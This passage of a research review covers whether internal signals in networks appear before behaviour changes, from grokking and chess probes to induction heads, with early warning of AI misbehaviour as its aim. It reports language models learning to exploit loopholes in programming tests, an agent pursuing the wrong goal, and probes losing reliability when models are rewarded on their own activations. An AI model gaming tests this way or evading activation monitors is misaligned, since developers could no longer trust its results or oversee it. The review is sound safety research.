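If m is 1, this limit is 50% when v is 1 and 9% when v is 0.1. Test errors should therefore become rarer as the classes tighten, even if the boundary does not move. The variance on the training set approximates v, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples per class.

The delay comes from two different time scales. Under assumptions about the network's shape and starting weights, the time needed to fit the training data grows like 1/η, where η is the learning rate. The time needed for the classes to tighten grows like 1/(λη), where λ is the strength of weight decay. With a tenth of the weight decay, tightening takes about ten times as long while the time to fit the training data hardly changes, so the network can spend a long period at perfect training accuracy before its classes tighten.

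Sakamoto and Sato trained an ordinary four-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits, with starting weights eight times larger than usual. Across five seeds, the spread within classes fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network fitted its training data. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier.

| | Han and colleagues | Sakamoto and Sato |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task with delayed generalisation | Modular arithmetic | Handwritten digits |
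| Network | Two-layer transformer | Four-layer ReLU network |
| What they divide the spread by | Squared distance between class means | Squared length of the longest activation |
| When the measure fell | From memorisation on, then sharply at generalisation | Together with test accuracy |

In both papers, classes tighten markedly around the time a network generalises. Their results on whether collapse is necessary are also compatible. Sakamoto and Sato's formula sets an upper limit on the error, so tight classes on the correct side of the boundary guarantee few mistakes. The formula still allows a network with looser classes to perform well, as Han and colleagues' image network does.

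Sakamoto and Sato disagree with Han and colleagues about timing and about what collapse explains. Sakamoto and Sato treat it as the reason for the delay, whereas Han and colleagues treat it as a by-product that often accompanies generalisation. The disagreement about timing may come partly from their different measures. If the class means move apart while the spread and the longest activation stay the same, Han and colleagues' ratio falls but Sakamoto and Sato's measure doesn't change. Something like this happened in Sakamoto and Sato's experiment with a small image transformer, where their measure and test accuracy followed different trends, while a ratio that also took account of the distance between classes fell as accuracy improved.

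The tasks also differ, because Sakamoto and Sato exclude modular arithmetic on the grounds that its answers are ordered numbers, not categories. Computing both measures in the same network as it groks would test whether the choice of measure matters. Until someone does this, the timing of the signal is uncertain. Han and colleagues' results suggest that it gives some warning, while Sakamoto and Sato's suggest almost none.

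Brains may also keep separating categories after behaviour has levelled off. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Do Mice Grok?*, reanalysed recordings from the smell-processing cortex of four mice. The mice had learned within eight days to tell one target odour from hundreds of others, and then practised for 18 more days. During that time their behaviour stayed nearly perfect, but their neural responses to target and non-target odours kept moving apart. Mice that practised for longer also tended to do better on new, harder odours. The mice first encountered these odours after the practice period, so nobody knows when the improvement happened. The recordings covered only about 15 to 20 neurons per mouse each day.

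### Regions that move towards the decision boundary

A network of ReLU units divides its inputs into regions. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, and inputs that switch on exactly the same units belong to the same region. Within a region, the network computes a single linear formula. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) has three regions. The output is 0 when x is below 0, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 2x − 1 when it is above 1. Real networks have vast numbers of regions, and these don't correspond to concepts, since two photographs of cats will usually lie in different ones.

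In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) measure how crowded the regions are near the data. They place a small frame of points around an input, on both sides of it along random directions. Then they count the units that are on for some of these points and off for others, since each such unit has a boundary running through the frame. They call this count local complexity. It requires neither labels nor a finished network, so it doesn't depend on hindsight as Nanda and colleagues' measures do.

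In many of the networks studied, local complexity near the training data fell, rose and then fell again. During the final fall, the region boundaries moved away from the training examples and gathered around the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes from one class to another. The network's output became smoother near the data and changed more sharply between classes.

The visible change that came with this was often greater robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. When Humayun and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on ordinary test images levelled off first. Accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise only after about 10,000 steps, and had almost caught up by step 200,000. They saw the same migration of regions in a transformer that grokked modular addition. Despite its title, the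 paper reports that networks with batch normalisation, a common method of rescaling activations, do not grok.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, ran similar experiments and explained part of the link to robustness. They prove that the density of regions near the data, which they call local complexity, limits how much the network's output can vary there, and that networks with lower-dimensional internal representations have lower local complexity.

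Local complexity has two weaknesses as an early warning. It may give little notice, since in a small network trained on handwritten digits, its final fall and the rise in robustness both began at about step 10,000. It is also a single number for the whole network, so researchers can use it to detect that the partition is changing but not to identify which distinction is forming. A researcher who saw it fall would not know whether the network was becoming robust to altered digits or starting to distinguish tests from real use.

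### Image generators that can do more than they show

The clearest example of the internal change coming first for a specific concept is from Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, to draw simple shapes from a description of their colour and size. The training images showed large red, large blue and small red circles, 2,048 of each. The test was to draw a small blue circle, a combination the models had never seen. Separate classifiers judged whether each generated image had the right colour and size.

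Early in training, the models got only one of the two properties right. If the colours differed more strongly than the sizes, for instance, a request for a small blue circle produced something closer to a large blue one. The models learned a concept faster when it changed the image more, much as stronger modes grow faster in linear networks.

Park and colleagues then tried three ways of getting a small blue circle from each checkpoint:

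- An ordinary prompt, with the description in the same form as in training.
- An internal intervention, which adds or subtracts the component for a concept, such as blue, in the model's activations.
- An exaggerated prompt, which asks for a stronger colour than usual, such as (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) in red, green and blue in place of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6).

None of the three methods worked before step 6,000. The internal intervention worked from about step 6,000 in all five training runs. Ordinary prompts started working around 2,000 steps later, at about step 8,000, in some runs and never worked in the others.

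Park and colleagues suggest that in the later phase the model learns to connect the prompt to an ability it already has. To test this, they replaced the part of earlier checkpoints that processes the prompt with the version from the end of training. In runs where ordinary prompts eventually worked, the combined model could draw small blue circles from about the step at which the interventions began to work. The delay before ordinary prompts work resembles the early gap in Pythia between what a probe can read and what the model outputs, although in Pythia the lag was at the output end of the network. Park and colleagues' evidence is stronger than a probe's because their interventions produced the right image.

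The gap also appeared with photographs of faces. Park and colleagues left women with hats out of the training images. Internal interventions began to produce a woman with a hat at around step 500,000, but ordinary prompts for one still failed after two million steps. A developer who tested this model only with ordinary prompts would have concluded that it lacked the ability.

However, the exaggerated prompts worked at about the same step as the internal intervention. They are a behavioural test that anyone who can choose the model's input can run. The 2,000-step lead therefore holds only over ordinary prompts, and a tester who also tried unusual ones would have found the ability just as early without examining the model's internals. It was easy to guess which prompts to exaggerate for small blue circles, but it would be harder for a concept that nobody had thought to test.

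In Park and colleagues' models, the ability to combine colour and size appeared suddenly, even inside the network. They contrast this with grokking, where the mechanism grows gradually during the plateau. Frequent internal tests would have detected the ability soon after it formed, but nothing Park and colleagues measured would have predicted it at step 5,000.

### What carries over to larger models

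These experiments show that a network can develop a mechanism well before the usual tests reveal it. The length of this delay is much less likely to generalize to other settings, because it depends on conditions the researchers chose.

One difference between these small tasks and language model training is the amount of data. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on about 3,800 pairs, 40,000 times each. Language models make only a few passes through most of their data, so they have less opportunity to memorise everything first and generalise later. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, and both losses dropped sharply together after a delay. Those runs no longer had a long period of perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy, though the progress measures might still have changed first.

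Grokking also depends on the training settings. Nanda and colleagues and Han and colleagues both used a weight decay of 1, ten times the 0.1 common in language model training. Sakamoto and Sato needed unusually large starting weights to produce a delay on handwritten digits. When they trained small transformers to classify news stories, questions and film reviews, grokking did not occur, even with enlarged starting weights. In two of these three tasks, test accuracy improved gradually as the classes tightened, so the two may be connected even without the delay. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the quantitative results from grokking experiments transfer to large-scale pretraining.

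Reliance on known answers is probably the hardest problem for early warning. Nanda and colleagues had a complete description of the finished algorithm, Han and colleagues had a correct label for every input, and Park and colleagues knew which combination of concepts they had left out. For a distinction such as whether a model is being tested or deployed, a researcher could label prompts in advance and track how well the model separates them. But nobody has a finished mechanism from which to derive the equivalent of the five frequencies. A researcher could look for one in a similar model that had already developed the behaviour, but that model might use a different mechanism. Local complexity does not require known answers, but it does not identify what has changed. The studies here also looked back over completed training runs, so none tested whether a researcher could have given a warning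 in time.

Fine-tuning resembles these conditions more than pretraining does in one way, because developers often train a model repeatedly on a small set of examples. The network could fit those examples first and change its broader behaviour later, which would leave time for an internal signal to appear. But a model already represents many concepts before fine-tuning, so the change to watch for might be that it starts using an existing grouping in a new way, as when Park and colleagues' models learned to connect ordinary prompts to an ability they already had.

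## Probing game-playing agents as they learn

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Training changes its weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

In a game, researchers know which goal the reward was meant to teach, and they can build new levels to check whether the agent pursues that goal or a different one that earned the same reward in training. Game-playing agents therefore allow a more direct test for goal-relevant concepts than image classifiers or networks that do arithmetic.

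### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it did not copy its concepts from human games. Its network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of the game's result, called the value. A search procedure uses both outputs to look ahead.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained the network for a million steps and tested when human chess concepts became readable. Some concepts, such as king safety and mobility, came from the formula that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate positions. Others were more specific, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe to each of the network's 20 layers at many checkpoints, using up to 100,000 positions from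 human games. They scored most of the graded concepts by

r² = 1 − (probe's average squared error) / (variance of the concept)

For example, if king safety has a variance of 4 and the probe's average squared error is 1, r² is 0.75.

A probe could score highly on a concept that AlphaZero had not computed, because the board determines all these concepts and a powerful enough probe could work them out from the raw position. McGrath and colleagues therefore kept the probes simple and fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board as a control. Probes could read the number of pieces each side had from the board and from every layer at every checkpoint, so this result was not evidence of learning. Many other concepts were more readable from the trained network's activations than from the board, which means that the network had partly computed them. As a further control, they fitted probes to random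 numbers. They also used the same positions from human games at every checkpoint, because a change in the positions that AlphaZero reached could otherwise look like a change in how it represented them.

The table compares the internal measurements with AlphaZero's play. The descriptions of style come from Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, who looked at 100 games between each pair of successive versions before seeing any of the measurements.

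| Training steps | Concepts and value estimates | Play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16,000 | Material (the worth of each side's pieces) starts to affect the value; Stockfish's overall score is barely readable | Crude grasp of material; loses pieces in complex exchanges |
| 32,000 | Many concepts start to become readable; king safety, threats and mobility start to affect the value | Solid grasp of material; standard openings spread rapidly between steps 25,000 and 60,000 |
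| 64,000 | Stockfish's score is readable from the middle layers (r² above 0.75) | Better judgement of king safety; scores 88–89% against the 32,000-step version |
| 128,000 | Readability of Stockfish's score levels off | Better judgement of which attacks will work; scores 67–71% against the 64,000-step version |

The concepts generally became readable at about the time AlphaZero's play changed. King safety may have come slightly earlier, since it began to affect the value around step 32,000 and Kramnik noticed the improvement in the 64,000-step version. But Kramnik compared versions tens of thousands of steps apart, so this doesn't establish a lead time.

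McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes show correlation, not what the network uses. Among the most extreme errors for Stockfish's overall score were 12 positions that the probe rated better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search deals with them, so AlphaZero's network seems to represent a similar evaluation that also accounts for them. A probe for truth in a language model could likewise pick up something close to truth, and its largest errors would be a good place to look for the difference.

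In a second training run, the agent developed its concepts at very similar times to the first. But when McGrath and colleagues compared agents from four runs on the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two strongly preferred one reply and two preferred another, though chess theory rates the replies as about equally good. Knowing which concepts an agent has may therefore not be enough to predict its choice when training rewards two options equally.

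### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that has no built-in model of the game but still plays as if it plans. The agent runs three rounds of computation before each move.

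Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan with two concepts, each defined for every square of the board:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

Each concept has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. Each of the agent's three layers has 32 numbers for every square, and the probe read only the numbers for the square it was labelling. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, a probe that always predicted it would be highly accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which counts all five labels equally and penalises both misses and false alarms. For box pushes, the score was about 0.87 from the final layer and 0.25 from the raw board. When the probe could also read the neighbouring squares, the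 scores rose to 0.94 and 0.52.

They then tested whether the agent used these concepts. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. During play, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In the final layer, this worked in 98.8% of levels when they redirected the agent's own path and in 80.6% when they redirected a box. Random directions of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively. This is much stronger evidence that the agent uses the concepts than AlphaZero's probes provide for that system.

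To find out when the plans appeared, Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training moves. At each checkpoint they refitted the probes and tested whether the agent benefited from extra computation. They made it stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved. The agent's gain from the extra rounds rose along with how well the probes could read its plans, and was reliable only at checkpoints where the plans were fairly readable. At about the same point in training, the plans also began to improve during the extra rounds. Bush and colleagues describe this as simultaneous emergence and don't report a lead time.

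Bush and colleagues' probes could hardly have given much warning, because their labels were the agent's own future moves. Early in training an agent moves erratically, so its path is hard to predict from anything. Part of the rise in the probes' scores may come from the agent's behaviour becoming more regular. AlphaZero's probes avoid this problem because their labels depend only on the board position. Bush and colleagues also intervened only on the fully trained agent, so they found when its plans became readable but not when it began to use them.

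### The agent that ran past the coin

In both of these games, the agents learned the goal their designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced an agent that did not. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. They trained the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

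When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles, so it had kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal. They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some effect.

Like many agents, this one had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. Two further experiments show that the actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. In 950 images from different stages of the game, whether a coin was present made no significant difference to the critic's prediction, but being at the end of the level raised it considerably. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the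 end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, even though the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall.

More varied training made the failure much less common. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and raising that percentage helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to make the trained agent pursue coins anywhere.

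Varying the goal's location during training did not always stop agents from relying on it. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used a similar task in which only 1% of the levels distinguished the cheese from the corner. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels still learned the wrong goal, which suggests that informative examples can be too rare to teach the right one, as with the rare distinctions in the linear theory. Agents learned the right goal when the training method selected levels on which they fell far short of the best possible score, so they saw the distinguishing levels more often.

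### What a monitor could have shown halfway through

In the CoinRun agent's training levels, the coin was always at the end of the level. A probe fitted to ordinary levels halfway through training therefore could not have distinguished the two. A probe fitted to edited levels that separated them might well have detected the coin, but that would not have been evidence of the agent's goal.

The critic would have been more useful. A researcher could have shown it images with and without the coin at each checkpoint, without knowing how the finished agent worked. If the coin never affected its prediction, that would have been a warning. But anyone who thought of removing the coin could also have moved it and watched the agent play. This behavioural test could have revealed the problem at the same checkpoint, and more reliably, because the critic's preference for the wall did not match what the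 actor did.

An internal measurement has a clearer advantage if it works on ordinary levels, before anyone suspects a problem with the coin. Langosco and colleagues mapped how strongly each pixel affected the critic's prediction. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, even in training levels. A researcher could have made such maps at every checkpoint and then decided to test the wall. But the maps were hard to interpret, and enemies and other hazards sometimes stood out too. Diagnosis is easier when the agent is a small decision tree whose rules a person can read, as in a case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026).

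### How goals change during training

An agent can also pursue a simpler goal for a while and then replace it with the intended one. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese on a small grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random place in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could on the way. It went straight to the cheese only in the last phase.

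Elliott and colleagues explain this sequence by a trade-off between performance and complexity. In their idealised model of learning, the favoured policy (way of choosing actions) is roughly the one with the lowest

n × regret + λ ln n

Here n is the amount of experience, and regret is how far the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible. λ measures the policy's complexity, and is lower when more changes to the weights don't affect its performance. Suppose heading for the corner has a regret of 0.1 and a λ of 5, while going to the cheese has a regret of 0 and a λ of 20. The corner policy is favoured until n reaches about 1,040. This resembles Marty and colleagues' account of when a network gives up a shortcut.

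In the experiment, the estimated complexity rose sharply as the regret fell, so this internal measure changed along with the behaviour and gave no clear warning. It also does not identify the new goal, which Elliott and colleagues identified from the directions the agent moved in.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape. Most agents trained on one goal and then another, and each was then offered pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents often kept their preference for features of the first goal after training on the second.

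Brown and Young modelled this with a few numbers per agent. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both equally until the goal object reaches a fixed total, say 4. After training on red crosses, red and cross are each worth 2. If the next goal is black crosses, they already have a value of 2 from their shape, so black and cross each gain only 1. Red crosses are now worth 5 and black crosses 4, so the agent prefers its old goal to the new one. The full model predicted preferences from the training history alone, but a version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, so order explained little of the variation. Such a model could help researchers decide which leftover goals to test for.

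Some internal changes come well before success. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed agents playing Atari games across 47 checkpoints. The agents' early layers had fixed random weights, and only a few neurons stayed active in the layers that learned. The set of active neurons settled by 15–30 million steps, and the score rose above zero 35–105 million steps later. But an agent can improve for a long time before its score crosses zero, and we can't tell what an agent is pursuing from which neurons are active.

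An agent's behaviour produces its training data, so a change in behaviour can come before a change in grouping as well as after it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes agents that first reach a goal by exploring. Training then makes the activations for states along the successful path more similar to the activation for the goal, and this similarity guides the agent back to the goal. The grouping therefore forms after the first success but before the agent succeeds reliably. A monitor could detect it during that interval, which would be early enough if occasional successes do no harm.

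### Language models that learn to cheat tests

The clearest lead time for a goal-relevant concept comes from language models trained by reinforcement learning. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded models for passing programming tests that had deliberate loopholes. For example, a program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any answer. They checked whether the programs worked with a complete set of tests that was not used in training. In the main experiment, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Over the last 60 steps, cheating rose to about 65% of solutions.

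At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues asked the model about solutions to programming problems. The model first got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, then at predicting what the flawed tests would accept, and then at explaining how to exploit them. All three abilities improved before sustained cheating began. Checkpoints that rarely cheated but scored highly on these questions came before ones that cheated often.

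This is real advance warning, but it came from a behavioural test in which two other language models graded the model's answers. The exaggerated prompts that revealed hidden abilities in image generators were also a behavioural test. Beigi and colleagues also found directions in the activations for the three abilities, and removing these reduced cheating while largely preserving coding skill. This suggests that the model uses what the directions encode, but it doesn't show that a probe would have given an earlier warning than the questions did. Isolated cheating can also appear before the model's output identifies it as cheating. In one example, the model used the always-equal object at step 40 and described it as a correct solution. By step 140, its output stated that this did not solve the problem.

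A monitor that reads activations also has to keep working as the model changes. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared the directions for three shortcut-related concepts before and after reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity was at least 0.99, whether or not the model had been able to cheat in training, so a probe fitted beforehand should remain valid. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tested a probe for cheating after every tenth update and found that it could become less reliable. The difference may be because some of its models were rewarded according to their own activations, which can reward a model for changing the activations the probe reads. Probes refitted at each checkpoint scored 0.97–0.98, where 1 is perfect. The refitting used stored examples from the original model, so a developer could do it during training without collecting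 new ones.

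## Language model pretraining: abrupt changes and what comes before them

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, before any training as an assistant or agent. Its average loss usually falls smoothly, but a smooth curve can be made up entirely of sudden changes.

Suppose a model has ten skills to learn, and its loss is the average of the ten skills' losses. Each skill's loss starts at 1 and drops to 0 within a different 1,000-step window. The first skill's loss drops between steps 0 and 1,000, the second's between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and so on.

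| Step | Loss on skill 3 | Loss on skill 7 | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 6,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 7,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The average falls in a straight line, although the model learns each skill abruptly. With 1,000 skills instead of ten, learning each one would lower the average by only 0.001.

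### Finding sudden changes without choosing the skills

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA that looks for such drops without a list of skills. It first separates the loss by example, so that each predicted token has its own curve. One token can depend on several skills, so POLCA also divides each change in a token's loss among different directions of weight change:

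change in loss along direction b ≈ (b · ∇L) × (b · Δθ)

Here ∇L is the gradient of that token's loss, and Δθ is the change in the weights between two checkpoints. The full method also corrects for curvature. For example, suppose a model has two weights, the gradient is (−2, 1) and both weights increase by 0.1. The loss changes by −0.2 along the first direction and by +0.1 along the second. The token's loss curve shows only the total, −0.1. POLCA then groups tokens whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

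Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, they recovered the position of each digit in the answer but not the skill of carrying a 1. At most 51% of the tokens in any of these groups involved a carry, compared with 97% in one of POLCA's groups. About 36% of POLCA's groups also had a sudden drop after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat. None of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did. The comparison somewhat favors POLCA, because it makes a separate set of groups for each direction and so has more chances to produce a nearly pure one.

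They also trained a 40-million-weight model on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained predictions of "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause.

POLCA can reveal a skill that nobody thought to test, but it dates the skill by the drop in loss, which is a change in the model's predictions. It therefore can't detect the skill before the model's behaviour changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues also used the finished run to choose their directions, discarding those along which the loss had not fallen by the end. The method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and they have tried it only on small models.

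To find out whether an internal change comes before a skill appears, researchers have to know which mechanism supports the skill. They have studied three such mechanisms closely.

### Induction heads

Language models get better at predicting a text as they read more of it, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage, and linked it to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in the text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs".

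This normally takes two heads in different layers. The first marks each position with the token before it, so the position of "Dursley" is marked as coming after "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the second head attends to positions with that mark and copies the token there. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones. In effect, the model groups positions by the token before them.

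Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. In those with more than one layer, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models came about 1–2% of the way through training. The change was visible as a small bump in the average loss.

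The models' predictions changed as expected. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

To test whether the two changes were connected, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. Each position in a text has a key, a list of numbers that an attention head uses to decide where to look. They let each head mix the key of a position with that of the position before it:

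new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The head learns s, a value between 0 and 1. If s is 0.5, the key at "Dursley" also describes "Mrs", so one head can do work that normally takes two. Olsson and colleagues call this a smeared key. If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show it too, and deeper models might show it earlier, and both happened.

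Ablation supports the same conclusion, since removing the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, and they call the evidence there correlational. Another change, such as learning to combine layers at all, could have produced both induction heads and other mechanisms for in-context learning.

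At this resolution, the internal and behavioural changes happened at the same time. The large models had only about 15 checkpoints each, so the internal change could have come slightly earlier without being detected. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found an earlier sign in a two-layer model with about 3 million weights. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same part of the activations. In-context learning appeared between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The internal change therefore came at least 2,000 steps earlier, but Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had seen what those heads later became.

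### Attention to grammar

The clearest case of an internal change that comes before an abrupt change is in BERT, a masked language model, which predicts hidden tokens rather than the next token. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied how some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, which they call syntactic attention structure. For example, one head might link verbs to their objects and another might link nouns to their adjectives.

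For each type of relation, they took the head that best identified the related word and counted how often it attended most strongly to the correct word. To measure grammatical ability, they used a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it scores the correct sentence higher, so random guessing would get 50%.

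They dated each change to the step t at which the score f bends upward most sharply, which is where this quantity is largest:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

If a score is 20, 22 and 50 at three evenly spaced checkpoints, the formula gives (50 − 22) − (22 − 20) = 26 at the middle one. It uses the score from Δ steps later, so anyone using it during training could date a change only some time after it began. With a Δ of 5,000 steps, this delay could take up much of a short lead.

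In all three of Chen and colleagues' training runs, the attention structure appeared suddenly, and grammatical ability improved sharply soon afterwards. Both changes happened while the loss was dropping steeply, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, so the attention structure appeared at most about 10,000 steps before the grammatical improvement.

Chen and colleagues then manipulated the structure during training by adding a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs.

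| Attention between related words | Loss on hidden tokens | Grammar score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the penalty stayed on throughout training, neither the structure nor the sharp gain in grammar appeared. General damage to the model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because rewarding the structure raised the loss even more but left the grammar score unchanged. Removing the penalty after a short time made the structure appear earlier and more strongly than usual. Longer penalties delayed and weakened the structure, and long enough ones prevented it from appearing. When the timing of the structure shifted, the gain in grammar still came after it.

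This is better evidence than an ablation of the finished model, because it bears on whether the model needs the structure to learn. But the penalty may also have suppressed something closely related, and grammar may depend on that.

Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the amount of structure and ability across 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seed. The structure may only need to reach a certain level, because in the training runs that rewarded it, the models' grammar began to improve while the structure was still growing.

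A model can also improve in another way. With the penalty, the loss began to fall quickly at about step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues' evidence suggests that these models relied more on distant words and less on nearby grammar. A monitor that tracked only grammatical attention would not have detected this change.

### Recalling facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found internal progress during a period when a model's performance did not improve. They trained a transformer with 44 million weights on invented biographies of 64,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The biographies varied in their wording, and they tested the model on unseen sentences about each person.

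Over 16,000 training steps, the model went through three phases. It quickly learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then levelled off at the lowest value possible without information about individuals. For example, with 200 equally likely universities, guessing gives a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3 nats. The model began to link people to their attributes only after this plateau.

To test what changed during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints of one model and then trained a second from scratch. At every step, they replaced the second model's attention patterns with those a saved checkpoint produced for the same text. These patterns determine which positions each attention head takes information from. The rest of the second model still had to learn. Patterns from later in the plateau made the second model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated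 the plateau.

The attention patterns had therefore become more useful while the loss stayed flat. Over the same period, the model also attended more to the person's name when predicting an attribute. Zucchet and colleagues suggest this explains the plateau. Until attention connects the attribute to the name, the error signal from a wrong attribute spreads over irrelevant words, and little of it reaches the place where the model could store the fact.

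Early in training, at steps 500 and 1,000, the model's patterns were worse than those of an untrained model. At those steps, the model attended mainly to the words that identify the type of attribute, such as "works for", which is enough to learn which employers are common. A monitor tracking attention to names would have shown a fall before the rise.

The internal change clearly comes first here, and its lead grows with the length of the plateau. That length is nearly proportional to the number of people. The plateau appeared with different learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and even in a network that replaced attention with another mechanism. However, a model trained on ordinary text learns many things at once, so its average loss might not show a plateau in learning one kind of fact.

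When recall emerged, the model also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data.

Other internal groupings settle later than these. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) examined checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 3 and found that the models became competent at word forms and syntax before their representations of meaning were stable. Grammar may not require stable meanings, so this result doesn't show behaviour coming before the grouping it depends on. But a probe for a meaning-related concept could need refitting long after the model starts writing grammatically.

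### Measuring how tightly the data constrain the weights

In all three cases, researchers had to know what to look for. The local learning coefficient, λ, can be used without that knowledge. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, and describes how precisely the weights near a checkpoint have to be set to keep the loss low. Researchers who use it to divide training into stages call their field developmental interpretability.

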